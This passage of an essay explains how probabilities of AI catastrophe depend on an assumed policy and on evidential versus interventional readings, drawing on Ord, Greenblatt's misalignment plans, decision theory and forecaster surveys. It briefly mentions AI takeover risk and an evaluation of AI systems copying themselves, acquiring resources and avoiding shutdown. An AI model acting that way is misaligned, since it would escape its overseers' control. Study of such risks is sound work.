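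## Stating which policy a catastrophe probability assumes

The employees who signed July's open letter wanted governments to be able to slow AI development. Whether governments will do so affects every estimate of the risk, including the laboratory head's. Her "10% if we release" specifies what her own company does now, but not what the law will require of other developers over the next ten years. She must have assumed something about those requirements, and a reader who assumes something else will misunderstand her figure.

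The baseline policy of a catastrophe probability is the course of action assumed in estimating it. The simplest way to see how much this policy matters is to start with a danger that nobody creates.

### An asteroid on a collision course

Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in twenty years if everyone leaves it alone. Governments could send a spacecraft to push it off course, and engineers think the push would work 80% of the time. With a mission, the probability of an impact is 50% × 20% = 10%. If governments are 90% likely to send one, the overall probability is

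0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 9% + 5% = 14%.

As with the laboratory, an insurer should use the overall figure of 14%, while governments deciding whether to pay for the mission should compare 10% with 50%.

Now suppose the mission is certain to fly and certain to work, so the overall probability is 0%. If a finance minister reads this figure, concludes that there is no danger and cancels the mission, the probability returns to 50%, because the 0% was correct only if the mission flew.

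For real asteroids, it makes sense to leave out the human response at first, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path without predicting what anyone will do. The philosopher Toby Ord told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that astronomers had found about 95% of the asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across, and that none of those they had found was on course to hit the Earth within 100 years.

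AI has no such starting point. If people did nothing, there would be no advanced AI and no risk from it. We also can't easily imagine companies making their systems more capable without trying to control them, since customers don't want a product that ignores their instructions. Anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe therefore has to decide which human efforts to assume.

### Four baselines

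The simplest baseline for a probability of AI catastrophe is that today's policy continues. That baseline is useful for a warning, but people may disagree about what today's policy is. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz describes a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as the path we were on before Anthropic's Mythos model and "mostly are still on". A forecaster who thinks governments have already begun to change course would mean something different by "today's policy".

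This baseline also goes out of date. Many of the direst climate predictions assumed the highest of four standard paths for greenhouse gas concentrations. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said it was now clear that the world was instead heading somewhere between the lowest two, partly because people had acted to cut emissions. The predictions may still be correct about the highest path, but they are a poor guide to what will happen now.

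A second baseline is that policy develops as the speaker expects, with each possible development weighted by its probability. A third is that someone adopts a named intervention, such as a law or a treaty.

The laboratory head's figures show how these three differ. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will soon require independent tests of every new AI model. The law would cover later models, including her rivals', but not the one she has already finished. Assume also that her choice doesn't affect whether the law passes, and that the outside observer thinks release is 70% likely whether or not it does.

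| | Today's rules continue | Testing law passes | Rules develop as she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| She releases the model | 12% | 7% | 10% |
| She delays | 5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| The observer's average | 9.9% | 5.7% | 8.2% |

Her 10% is an average, 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 7%. It is conditional on what she does but averages over what governments do. If the law fails, she should raise it to 12%, even though she has learned nothing new about the model.

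The fourth baseline is that someone builds superintelligence now, with present methods. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, recommends separating the probability of catastrophe under this assumption from one's all-things-considered probability. The first depends on how hard it is to build superintelligence safely, and the second also depends on how competently humanity goes about it. The head might put the first at 50% and still hold her 10%, because she doesn't expect anyone to build such a system so soon or in that way.

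One commenter on the post objects that people won't build superintelligence with present techniques, so a figure that assumes they will could greatly overstate the risk. He accepts the question itself but expects others to quote a person's answer as a forecast of what will happen. In the head's case, a reader would mistake her 50% for her 10%.

### Ord's one in ten

Readers of Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* can easily make the opposite mistake of treating its estimates as the odds if humanity carries on as it is. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 6 from all causes together, and at 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence" alone. He writes that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and start taking the risks very seriously. He says they would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual.

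Toby Ord compares business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects humanity to remove one of them before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, two bullets give a risk of 1 in 3, and one bullet gives his estimate of 1 in 6. The comparison covers all the risks together, so it doesn't imply that his estimate for AI would double from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 under business as usual.

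Ord's way of counting suits someone who wants to know what will probably happen. But a government that relaxes because Ord already expects it to act would make the finance minister's mistake. Ord also says that people could bring the risk below his estimates by doing better than he expects.

An average like this can also stay the same while its components change. In 2024 Ord said that none of his figures had changed very much. He thought that the race between the largest technology companies had raised the risk from AI and that governments' new interest had lowered it. The risk under business as usual may therefore have risen while a serious response became more likely, and a reader who saw only "1 in 10" in both years would miss both changes.

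The event should be defined too. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, by the forum writer MichaelA, points out that "unaligned" is unclear. It could cover only systems that pursue goals of their own, or also systems that faithfully obey a dictator. If Ord meant only the first kind, his total for all AI catastrophes might be higher than 1 in 10.

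### Two advisers who both say 20%

Suppose a minister asks two advisers for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and both answer "about 20%". The first thinks the risk is 40% without strong regulation and 5% with it, and that regulation is 57% likely:

0.43 × 40% + 0.57 × 5% = 17.2% + 2.85% = 20.05%.

The second thinks the risk is 21% without regulation and 19% with it, and that regulation has a 50% chance of happening, which gives an overall risk of 20%.

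The minister is deciding whether to regulate, and the advisers disagree about how much regulation would reduce the risk. If a campaign made regulation ten percentage points more likely, the first adviser's probability of catastrophe would fall by 3.5 points and the second's by 0.2. The second may still favour regulation, since even a two-point cut in the risk of catastrophe could be worth a lot. These estimates assume that each adviser's figures with and without regulation differ because of what regulation would do, not because of what the adoption of a law would reveal about the world.

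Now add a third adviser, who agrees with the first about the 40% and the 5% but thinks regulation is only 10% likely.

| | Without regulation | With regulation | Chance of regulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 40% | 5% | 57% | 20% |
| Second adviser | 21% | 19% | 50% | 20% |
| Third adviser | 40% | 5% | 10% | 36.5% |

The first and third would both tell the minister that regulation cuts the risk by 35 points. They disagree only about whether she will regulate, and she knows more about that than they do. A newspaper would still report that the first two agree and that the third is far more worried.

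The risk "with regulation" can also be an unstated average over different futures, because a government can repeal a law just as a laboratory can drop a pledge. If the 5% assumes that the law stays in force, and there is a 40% chance of repeal before it does any good, the risk after the minister passes it is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%. Passing the law then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 35.

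### Greenblatt's five plans

Researchers have begun to publish a separate probability of catastrophe for each policy. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five ways the world might deal with AI systems whose goals differ from their makers', and orders them by how much political will each requires. Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

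| Plan | Who acts, and what it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperate closely, which allows ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety |
| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power and little support |
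| E | Hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort |

He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. This 68-point gap is much wider than the laboratory head's six points. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers his overall estimate by 6.8 points.

Greenblatt later worked on *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which America and China agree to slow AI development, a course its authors also call Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors think Plan A, or something like it, is 5–20% likely. With Greenblatt's 7% risk under Plan A, that plan would add only 0.35 to 1.4 points to the overall risk, so the total depends mostly on how dangerous the other plans are. It would be between 61% and 72% if they were all as dangerous as Plan E, and close to 7% if they were all nearly as safe as Plan A. Someone could therefore accept both of Greenblatt's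 extreme figures and still report almost any total between them.

The plans' likelihoods also matter for deciding where to work. Greenblatt recommended that people concentrate mainly on Plans C and D, although Plan A is the safest. Suppose a new safety technique would cut the risk by ten percentage points under any plan where it is used. Under a plan that is 40% likely, it lowers the overall risk by four points, but under one that is 5% likely, it lowers it by only half a point. The calculation is different for someone who could make Plan A more likely. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points, more than the technique does under the 5% plan. So Greenblatt did not contradict himself when he said in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile.

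A plan's name isn't enough to identify the policy a probability assumes. In Greenblatt's 2025 list, Plan B means that the US government secures a lead for safety work, while Mowshowitz summarises Plan B of *AI 2040* as "Fight China", meaning sabotaging other countries' projects to buy time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the *AI 2040* team, gives a roughly 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even under Plan A. We can't conclude that he is twice as pessimistic as Greenblatt, because Greenblatt's 7% was for an AI takeover under an earlier version of Plan A.

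Even a detailed plan leaves much to forecast. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, calls it a "wish list" and explains that *AI 2040* stipulates that America makes good choices. Everyone else, including China, behaves as the authors expect, and may try to cheat. Alexander also worries that the deal would collapse if it went on too long, and notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A probability "given Plan A" must therefore include some chance that the plan fails after governments adopt it. It may also include some chance that the plan leads to a better policy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut development down completely.

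### Yudkowsky's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wants people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. His first reason, in the thread that the LessWrong post reproduces, is that "you want action-conditional doom", a probability of doom for each thing people might do. He adds that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how the world works, like the minister's first two advisers. He also thinks that most people have had no training in expressing such numbers, and that p(doom) has become part of people's identity, like an astrological sign. He suggests asking instead for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction.

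One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit himself, in an essay that measured humanity's chances in log-odds. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio.) Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about changing the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. The distinction is useful to the laboratory head because she might trust her estimate of the change more than her 10%. Delaying cuts her odds of catastrophe by about 63%, from 1:9 (10%) to 1:24 (4%). If she later decided that releasing carried a 20% risk, the same cut would put the risk at 8.6% if she delayed.

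Yudkowsky's question has gaps too. One commenter asked whether he meant a United Nations treaty, a rule made by American regulators, or the conduct of twenty people at the top laboratories. The same commenter asked why it had to be a single policy, since several might work together even if none would be enough alone. Another replied that "X and Y" is also a policy. That resolves the problem with "sufficient" but not the one with "necessary", because if a treaty and a domestic ban would each prevent extinction alone, neither is necessary.

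A third objection is that no policy brings the probability to zero, so the question needs a threshold. The laboratory head's delay, which leaves a risk of 4%, counts as preventing catastrophe if the threshold is 5% but not if it is 1%. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution with a risk of 50% or less, but couldn't find the source.

A defender of the question thought this was pedantic. If someone asks how to fix a door, we tell them to replace the hinge without adding that a new hinge has a certain probability of working. The defender saw the question as a way to get people talking about causes. Another commenter replied that fixing a door is far easier than shaping the future. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within fifty years, though people could have sensibly discussed which policies would make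 peace more likely.

Yudkowsky is right that a decision-maker needs a probability for each possible action, and those figures should be published alongside the overall one. One of the commenters found it "totally reasonable" to ask for someone's probability of an AI takeover and thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk without ever giving an overall figure, though he finds numbers conditional on a strategy and on how hard the technical problem turns out to be most valuable. An overall figure is useful to insurers and also helps a government compare AI with other dangers. It can expose inconsistencies too. If the first adviser gave his 40% and 5%, called regulation unlikely and still reported 20% overall, the minister could tell that one of his claims was wrong.

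### A template

To give a usable figure, a forecaster has to specify the event, the period, the actor, the policy, and what "if" means. "The risk if governments regulate" can mean either the risk we would estimate after learning that they had regulated, or the risk if someone made them regulate.

| | The head's 10% | Ord's 1 in 10 | The first adviser's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI causes human extinction or comparably severe and permanent harm | Unaligned AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | "Catastrophe", undefined |
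| Period | The next ten years | 100 years from 2020 | Missing |
| Actor | Her laboratory | Humanity as a whole | Missing |
| Policy | Release now, with a 40% chance of a testing law | The response Ord expects | No "strong regulation", undefined |
| Reading | The risk if she chooses to release | Not needed, since the figure isn't conditional on an act | Missing |

The minister couldn't act on the adviser's figures, precise as they looked, until he told her which government would regulate and what the law would contain. The laboratory head can answer the reporter in two sentences: "The chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad in the next ten years is about 10% if we choose to release this model now, and 4% if we choose to delay it. Both figures assume a 40% chance that governments make independent testing compulsory."

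## Separating what a policy reveals from what it does

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 26% given a pause in AI development and 19% given no pause. Both figures can be correct even if a pause would cut the risk by more than a third, because "given a pause" can mean either learning that a pause happens or causing one. The minister could therefore be mistaken if she concluded from these figures that a pause would be dangerous.

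On the evidential reading, the probability of catastrophe given a pause is P(C | pause), the probability we should hold once we learn that a pause has happened. Governments pause for reasons, so learning of a pause also gives us evidence about the world. On the interventional reading, it is P(C | do(pause)), the probability of catastrophe if someone imposed a pause while everything that normally leads to pauses stayed as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish the two, and wrote in a passage that Liu and Price reproduce that "actions change the probabilities that acts normally obey". For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one.

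### Why a pause can look dangerous

The adviser's figures come from a simple model. He thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the AI systems companies are building are dangerous. If they are, warning signs will probably appear, and governments will pause development with probability 0.6. If they aren't, governments will pause with probability 0.1. The risk of catastrophe depends on both the danger and the pause:

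| | AI is dangerous | AI is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 30% | 2% |
| No pause | 50% | 5% |

A pause lowers the risk in both columns. To get his evidential figures, the adviser first works out what a pause would tell him about the danger:

P(pause) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

P(dangerous | pause) = 0.30 / 0.35 = 86%

P(C | pause) = 0.86 × 30% + 0.14 × 2% = 26%

If there is no pause, the probability of danger falls to 0.20 / 0.65 = 31%, and the risk is 0.31 × 50% + 0.69 × 5% = 19%.

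Imposing a pause doesn't make AI any more or less likely to have been dangerous in the first place, so for the interventional figures the probability of danger stays at 50%:

P(C | do(pause)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%

P(C | do(no pause)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

Learning that there was a pause indicates a higher risk than learning that there was none, because pauses happen mostly where the danger is evident, but imposing a pause lowers the risk by 11.5 percentage points.

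Both readings average the same two risks and differ only in the weights. Let z stand for each possible case in turn, here "dangerous" and "not dangerous", and let Σ mean adding up over the cases. The evidential figure is

P(C | pause) = Σ P(C | pause, z) × P(z | pause),

and the interventional figure comes from what statisticians call the adjustment formula:

P(C | do(pause)) = Σ P(C | pause, z) × P(z).

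Anyone who heard only that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 had some reason to worry more about those models, even if the pause made them safer.

Evidential figures can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a pause has no effect on risk, but competent governments are more likely to order one. Half of all governments are competent. The competent ones pause 80% of the time and face a 5% risk, while the others pause 20% of the time and face a 25% risk. The risk is then 9% given a pause and 21% given no pause, but imposing a pause would leave it at 15%. Greenblatt's 7% for a world of close government cooperation may be low partly for this reason, since governments capable of such cooperation might handle AI well under other plans too.

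The adjustment formula gives the right answer only if the cases cover everything that influences both the pause and the catastrophe. An adviser who adjusts for danger but not competence will still credit the pause with some of the effect of good government. He can also adjust for too much. If a pause works by giving researchers time to find faults, and he compares only worlds in which they find the same number of faults, he has removed the benefit he wanted to measure. His 30% and 2% are judgements, since nobody has a long record of AI pauses to study, and applying the formula correctly doesn't show that they are accurate.

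### What "do(pause)" leaves open

The notation specifies that a pause happens, but not who imposes it. The adviser's 30% and 2% describe pauses that governments chose for themselves, mostly because something had alarmed them. A government forced to pause by a court or an ally may put less effort into enforcement. If a government pauses when nobody can see any danger, companies will resist harder than they would after an accident.

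Suppose an imposed pause has only a 50% chance of holding, and a failed pause leaves the risk unchanged. The risk after imposing a pause is then 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 27.5% ≈ 22%, which is half the reduction implied by the adviser's figures.

Timing can matter as much. If the pause comes after companies have trained the dangerous systems, it might lower the risk in the dangerous case only from 50% to 45%. The overall risk with the pause would then be 23.5%. The minister also has to decide what to stop. A ban on large training runs would leave existing models in use, whereas an order to switch off data centres would not. Either could drive the work abroad if other countries don't join in.

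So "the risk if we pause" is still an average over several policies. The adviser could narrow it by specifying that her government bans training runs above a stated size for two years from January, with inspectors in every large data centre.

### Which reading a decider needs

An insurer who hears on the news that governments have paused should use 26%, since he only wants the best forecast. The minister should compare 16% with 27.5%, because the danger doesn't depend on her decision.

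She can do better still by finding out why governments pause. Suppose that in the adviser's model, governments pause exactly when a test report is alarming, which happens 60% of the time if AI is dangerous and 10% if it isn't. All his earlier figures stay the same, but we can now work out the risks for a minister who has read the report.

| What the minister has read | Risk if she pauses | Risk if she doesn't |
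|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 27.5% |
| An alarming report | 26% | 44% |
| A reassuring report | 11% | 19% |

The adviser originally compared pausing after an alarming report (26%, middle row) with not pausing after a reassuring one (19%, bottom row). Within each row, pausing is safer. Once the minister has read the report, she learns nothing more about the danger from her own decision, so for her the two readings agree.

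The laboratory head is in the same position. She already took the test results into account in her 10% and 4%, so she can ignore what a delay would reveal. If she announces a delay, an outsider who hasn't seen the results may suspect that the tests went badly, and his estimate of the risk could rise even though the delay lowers the risk.

### Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the best news, which seems to be bad advice for a minister who hasn't read the report. For her, 19% is better news than 26%, so they would apparently tell her not to pause. Philosophers usually argue about such advice using a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb.

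You can take a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected you to take both. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through a version in which the million is 90% likely to be there if you take one box and 10% likely if you take both. On the evidential reading, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

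Causal decision theorists take both boxes. The million is already there or it isn't, so P(million | do(one box)) equals P(million | do(two boxes)), and whatever that probability is, taking both gets you $1,000 more.

The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, causal theorists reply that the game rewards irrational people, and that even they would have got another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Causal theorists can also accept that it would be rational to become someone who takes one box, provided you do it before the prediction, when it can still influence the predictor.

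Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, responds to philosophers who dismiss the puzzle as science fiction by arguing that the predictor doesn't need to be very good. With these prizes, evidential theorists will take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and Neal thinks ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose would be enough to reach that accuracy. He argues that in such a realistic case you should clearly take both boxes.

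Near-perfect prediction would be different. Neal thinks a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating your thoughts, and on some theories of consciousness you then couldn't tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, Neal concludes that even a causal theorist should take only one box. No report or forecast about AI policy comes close to that accuracy, so the realistic version is the better guide for a minister.

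### Knowing your own reasons

In the early 1980s the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used an argument now known as the tickle defence to try to show that evidential theorists, too, should take both boxes. If your little finger tickled whenever the million was in the box, then once you noticed whether it tickled, your choice would give you no further evidence about the money. Real choosers have no such tickle, but Eells thought that knowing their own beliefs and desires could make their choice uninformative in the same way, as the test report did for the minister.

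*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) explains the steps using an imagined world where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. T stands for a full description of what the chooser believes and wants.

1. Eells assumes that the gene can influence whether she smokes only through her beliefs and desires. Among people who share T, those with the gene are therefore no more likely to smoke: P(smoke | T, gene) = P(smoke | T, no gene).
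2. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so she is certain of T and can leave it out: P(smoke | gene) = P(smoke | no gene).
3. If the gene makes smoking no more likely, smoking is no sign of the gene: P(gene | smoke) = P(gene | don't smoke).
4. Smoking is therefore no sign of cancer either, and an evidential theorist who enjoys cigarettes can smoke.

Ramsey, whom Huttegger quotes, claimed that a present choice of ours is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event", though other people may treat it as a sign of the past. If he was right, a minister deciding whether to pause a policy never has to worry about what her own pause would reveal, even if she doesn't know her reasons. This claim is stronger than Eells's argument, which covers only people who know their reasons.

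David Lewis, a causal theorist, objected that many people may be influenced by something besides their beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong those are, and that a decision theory should help them too. Suppose the minister has caught the anxiety of some engineers she met, without noticing where it came from. Her leaning towards a pause is then evidence that AI is dangerous, and she should take that evidence into account when assessing both options. If it raises her probability of danger from 50% to 70%, the risk becomes 21.6% with a pause and 36.5% without, so pausing is still safer.

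Huttegger replies that a fair comparison of the two theories should consider people who can apply them properly. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare the theories at their best, but the minister needs advice that works with the self-knowledge she has. Neal's version of Newcomb's problem rules out the tickle by requiring that nothing the chooser knows, including any inclination she notices in herself, should change how accurate she thinks the predictor is, given her choice. He and Eells would disagree about whether a fully self-aware person could ever be in that position.

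### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how a person gets from her first thoughts to full knowledge of her reasons. Skyrms, whose updating rule moved the laboratory head from 70% to 7%, showed that the details of this process matter. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the chooser's probability of taking both boxes rises whenever taking both has the higher evidential value and falls whenever taking one does.

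Taking one box has the higher expected value as long as the million is more likely if she takes one box than if she takes two, by more than 0.1 percentage points, because the $1,000 she gives up is 0.1% of $1 million. If the gap stays at 80 points, as in Huttegger's figures, she ends up certain that she will take one box.

To represent the tickle defence, Skyrms supposed instead that the gap is wide while she is undecided and closes as she becomes certain of either choice. If the gap is 320 × x × (1 − x) points, where x is her probability of taking both boxes, then it is 80 points at x = 50%. Starting there, she leans more towards one box until x is about 0.03%. The gap is then 0.1 points and the two choices have the same value, so she stops there. Skyrms describes such a person as almost sure about taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". With these numbers, she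 ends up taking both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will.

Huttegger thinks Skyrms lets the agent in Newcomb's problem stop deliberating too early, because she has more to learn about herself as long as her choice is still evidence about the money, even if the two choices currently look equally good. In Huttegger's model, the gap between the probability of the money if she takes one box and if she takes both keeps shrinking as she deliberates, however certain she is about what she will do. She may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap drops below 0.1 percentage points she starts to lean towards both, and she ends up certain that she will take both.

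Huttegger admits that this fails if she believes hidden factors influence her choice and the predictor knows about them. She then can't regard herself as acting with what he calls integrity, which means that her choice rests only on her own beliefs, desires and decision rule.

An agent facing Newcomb's problem needs almost perfect self-knowledge because the million is so much larger than the thousand, but the minister needs far less. Suppose she has only a rough idea of why she is inclined to pause, and thinks danger is 60% likely given that she pauses and 40% likely given that she doesn't. On the evidential reading, the risk is 18.8% if she pauses and 23% if she doesn't, so even an evidential theorist would advise her to pause.

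Khan found that Huttegger's model doesn't reconcile evidential and causal decision theory in every case. For example, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death is very good at predicting where she will be. Surviving has a utility of 10, and fleeing subtracts 1. An evidential theorist tells her to stay, since Death will probably find her either way and staying avoids that loss. For a causal theorist, each choice looks worse as soon as she leans towards it, and more sophisticated causal theorists have her flee with probability 47.4%.

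Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and b the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10a and fleeing is worth 9 − 10b, so staying is better when a + b is more than 0.9. Khan supposes that a and b move towards each other at equal rates as she learns about herself, so their sum stays the same. If she starts with a = 1% and b = 99%, the sum is 1 and she ends up certain that she will stay, not at 47.4%. A government choosing which of two data centres to inspect has a similar problem if the company can predict the choice and move its work to the other one.

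### Levi's objection to both theories

Levi thought the whole dispute depended on choosers assigning probabilities to their own options, which he thought they shouldn't do while deliberating. He argued that if deliberation rules out such predictions, both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory face problems wherever they conflict.

His reason is that people usually describe the predictor's skill as the probability of a choice given a prediction. Suppose that 90% of the people he expects to take one box do so, and 10% of those he expects to take both. To compare her options on the evidential reading, the chooser needs the probability of the prediction given her choice. If q is the probability that he predicted one box, this is

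P(predicted one | takes one) = 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)).

The answer is 90% when q = 50%, but 50% when q = 10%. The denominator is the probability that she will take one box, which is an act credence. If she can't have act credences while choosing, she can't do the calculation, and Levi concluded that she doesn't face a proper decision problem.

In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, Joyce had already replied that nothing in causal decision theory forces people to predict their own acts. For example, the $1,000 advantage of taking both boxes holds whatever the chooser expects to do. Levi wasn't satisfied, and asked how causal theorists' advice ever differs from that of Leonard Savage, whose standard theory of 1954 gives acts no probabilities, if they don't need act credences either. Causal theorists answer that Savage left people free to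 choose the wrong states, and that the states should describe what each act would cause.

Levi's argument also depends on how the problem is stated. Neal, responding to an earlier paper by Levi, finds it more natural to give the predictor's accuracy separately for people who take one box and people who take both. The chooser then starts with the 90% and 10% she needs. Evidential and causal theorists still disagree about what she should do, even though neither has used an act credence.

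Levi's point does apply, however, to the minister in the pause example. If she thinks danger is 50% likely overall, 86% likely given that she pauses and 31% likely given that she doesn't, she must also assign a 35% probability to pausing. If Levi is right, she can't hold all three figures while she is choosing, so she can't use the 26% and the 19%. She can still calculate the 16% and the 27.5%, because they depend only on how likely AI is to be dangerous and what a pause would do in each case.

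## Collecting conditional forecasts that people will act on

The minister's adviser could give her both evidential and interventional figures because he had built the model himself. Most published conditional figures, however, come from surveys in which researchers describe an event, ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened, and report the median answer. Each forecaster gives a single number, and readers have to work out whether it is evidential or interventional.

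### What 22 forecasters meant by "if"

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the two groups argued for eight weeks over the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried forecasters lowered their figures. Three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, so part of the fall was a forecast of what governments would do.

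The forecasters also considered 33 events that might happen by 2030, for about ten minutes each, and four that they studied for about an hour. For each event they answered the question: if this happens, "what is your probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?" Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the question can be read in two ways. They believe, based on the participants' written reasons, that most people considered what the event would reveal about the world, which is the evidential reading. They warn that the answers are therefore little help in judging whether an event would itself make things better or worse.

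These are the worried group's medians for some of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| International agreements enforce a pause of six months or more | 5% | 9% | 22% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% |
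| Escalating warning shots (ten-minute answer) | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| Escalating warning shots (one-hour answer) | 5% | 17% | 23% |

The relationship in the first row can only be evidential. If the five researchers halved their estimates, it would probably be because they had learned something reassuring, but paying them to announce lower numbers would not reduce the risk. The second row is harder to interpret. Six months without progress could hardly cut the risk from 22% to 9% by itself, so the forecasters were probably also considering what else governments could do if they could enforce such an agreement.

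"Escalating warning shots" are two separate events in which AI systems kill large and growing numbers of people. They would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had hoped, which raises the estimate, but they might also frighten governments into acting, which lowers it. After ten minutes the worried group's median went up to 37%, and after an hour it went down to 17%. Perhaps the longer exercise gave people time to think about the response, though in a group of 11, a few people changing their minds can also move the median a long way. The sceptics' answer rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. They had expected society to deal with early signs of harm, so killings on that scale would prove them wrong about both the technology and the response.

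Neither 37% nor 17% helps a government much, because it can choose only how to respond after AI kills people, not whether that happens. To choose a response, it needs to compare, for example, the risk if warning shots are followed by a ban on new training runs with the risk if the same warning shots are followed by no action.

Forecasters can also imagine different events when they read the same words. One question was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Some of the worried forecasters thought this finding would be bad news because it would mean AI was advancing quickly, while others thought it would be good news because it would show that the evaluators were doing their job. Rosenberg and colleagues add that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may picture a case that only just meets the definition,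 while a more worried person may picture an AI resisting a powerful government.

The forecasters did not supply the last column of the table themselves. The researchers worked it out from the other answers with the law of total probability. One participant, for example, put the overall risk at 30%, the chance that the safety researchers would halve their estimates at 20%, and the risk if they did at 15%. The risk if they didn't must then be

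(30% − 0.2 × 15%) / 0.8 = 33.75%.

Calculating the risk without a pause from the overall risk, the chance of a pause and the risk with a pause works only for evidential answers. The minister's adviser puts the overall risk at 21.35% and the chance of a pause at 35%. If he had given his interventional figure of 16% for the risk with a pause, the calculation would put the risk without one at 24.2%, which is neither his evidential figure (19%) nor his interventional one (27.5%).

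For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI and existential risk, to find questions about the events that would change people's minds the most. But an informative event may signal danger without causing it. A minister who wants to know what to do has to ask about things she can change, and she has to ask explicitly for the interventional reading. She could say, "Suppose a court orders a pause for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is."

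Most of the 2023 questions will have answers by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that these answers may give early clues about which group forecasts AI better. But they will mainly test how well the groups judged the chance of each event. The conditional figures concern 2100, and each event has one figure for if it happens and one for if it doesn't, so only one of them can ever be tested.

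### Holding the danger fixed

A later study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), came closer to the interventional reading by changing the order of the questions. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people might cause with the help of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The forecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the median expert's baseline was 0.3%.

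The experts then considered 13 capabilities that language models might turn out to have. If a model matched the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. This question, like those of 2023, can be read in more than one way. A high score might mean that the model could help a terrorist, and it would also suggest that AI was improving faster than the experts had thought.

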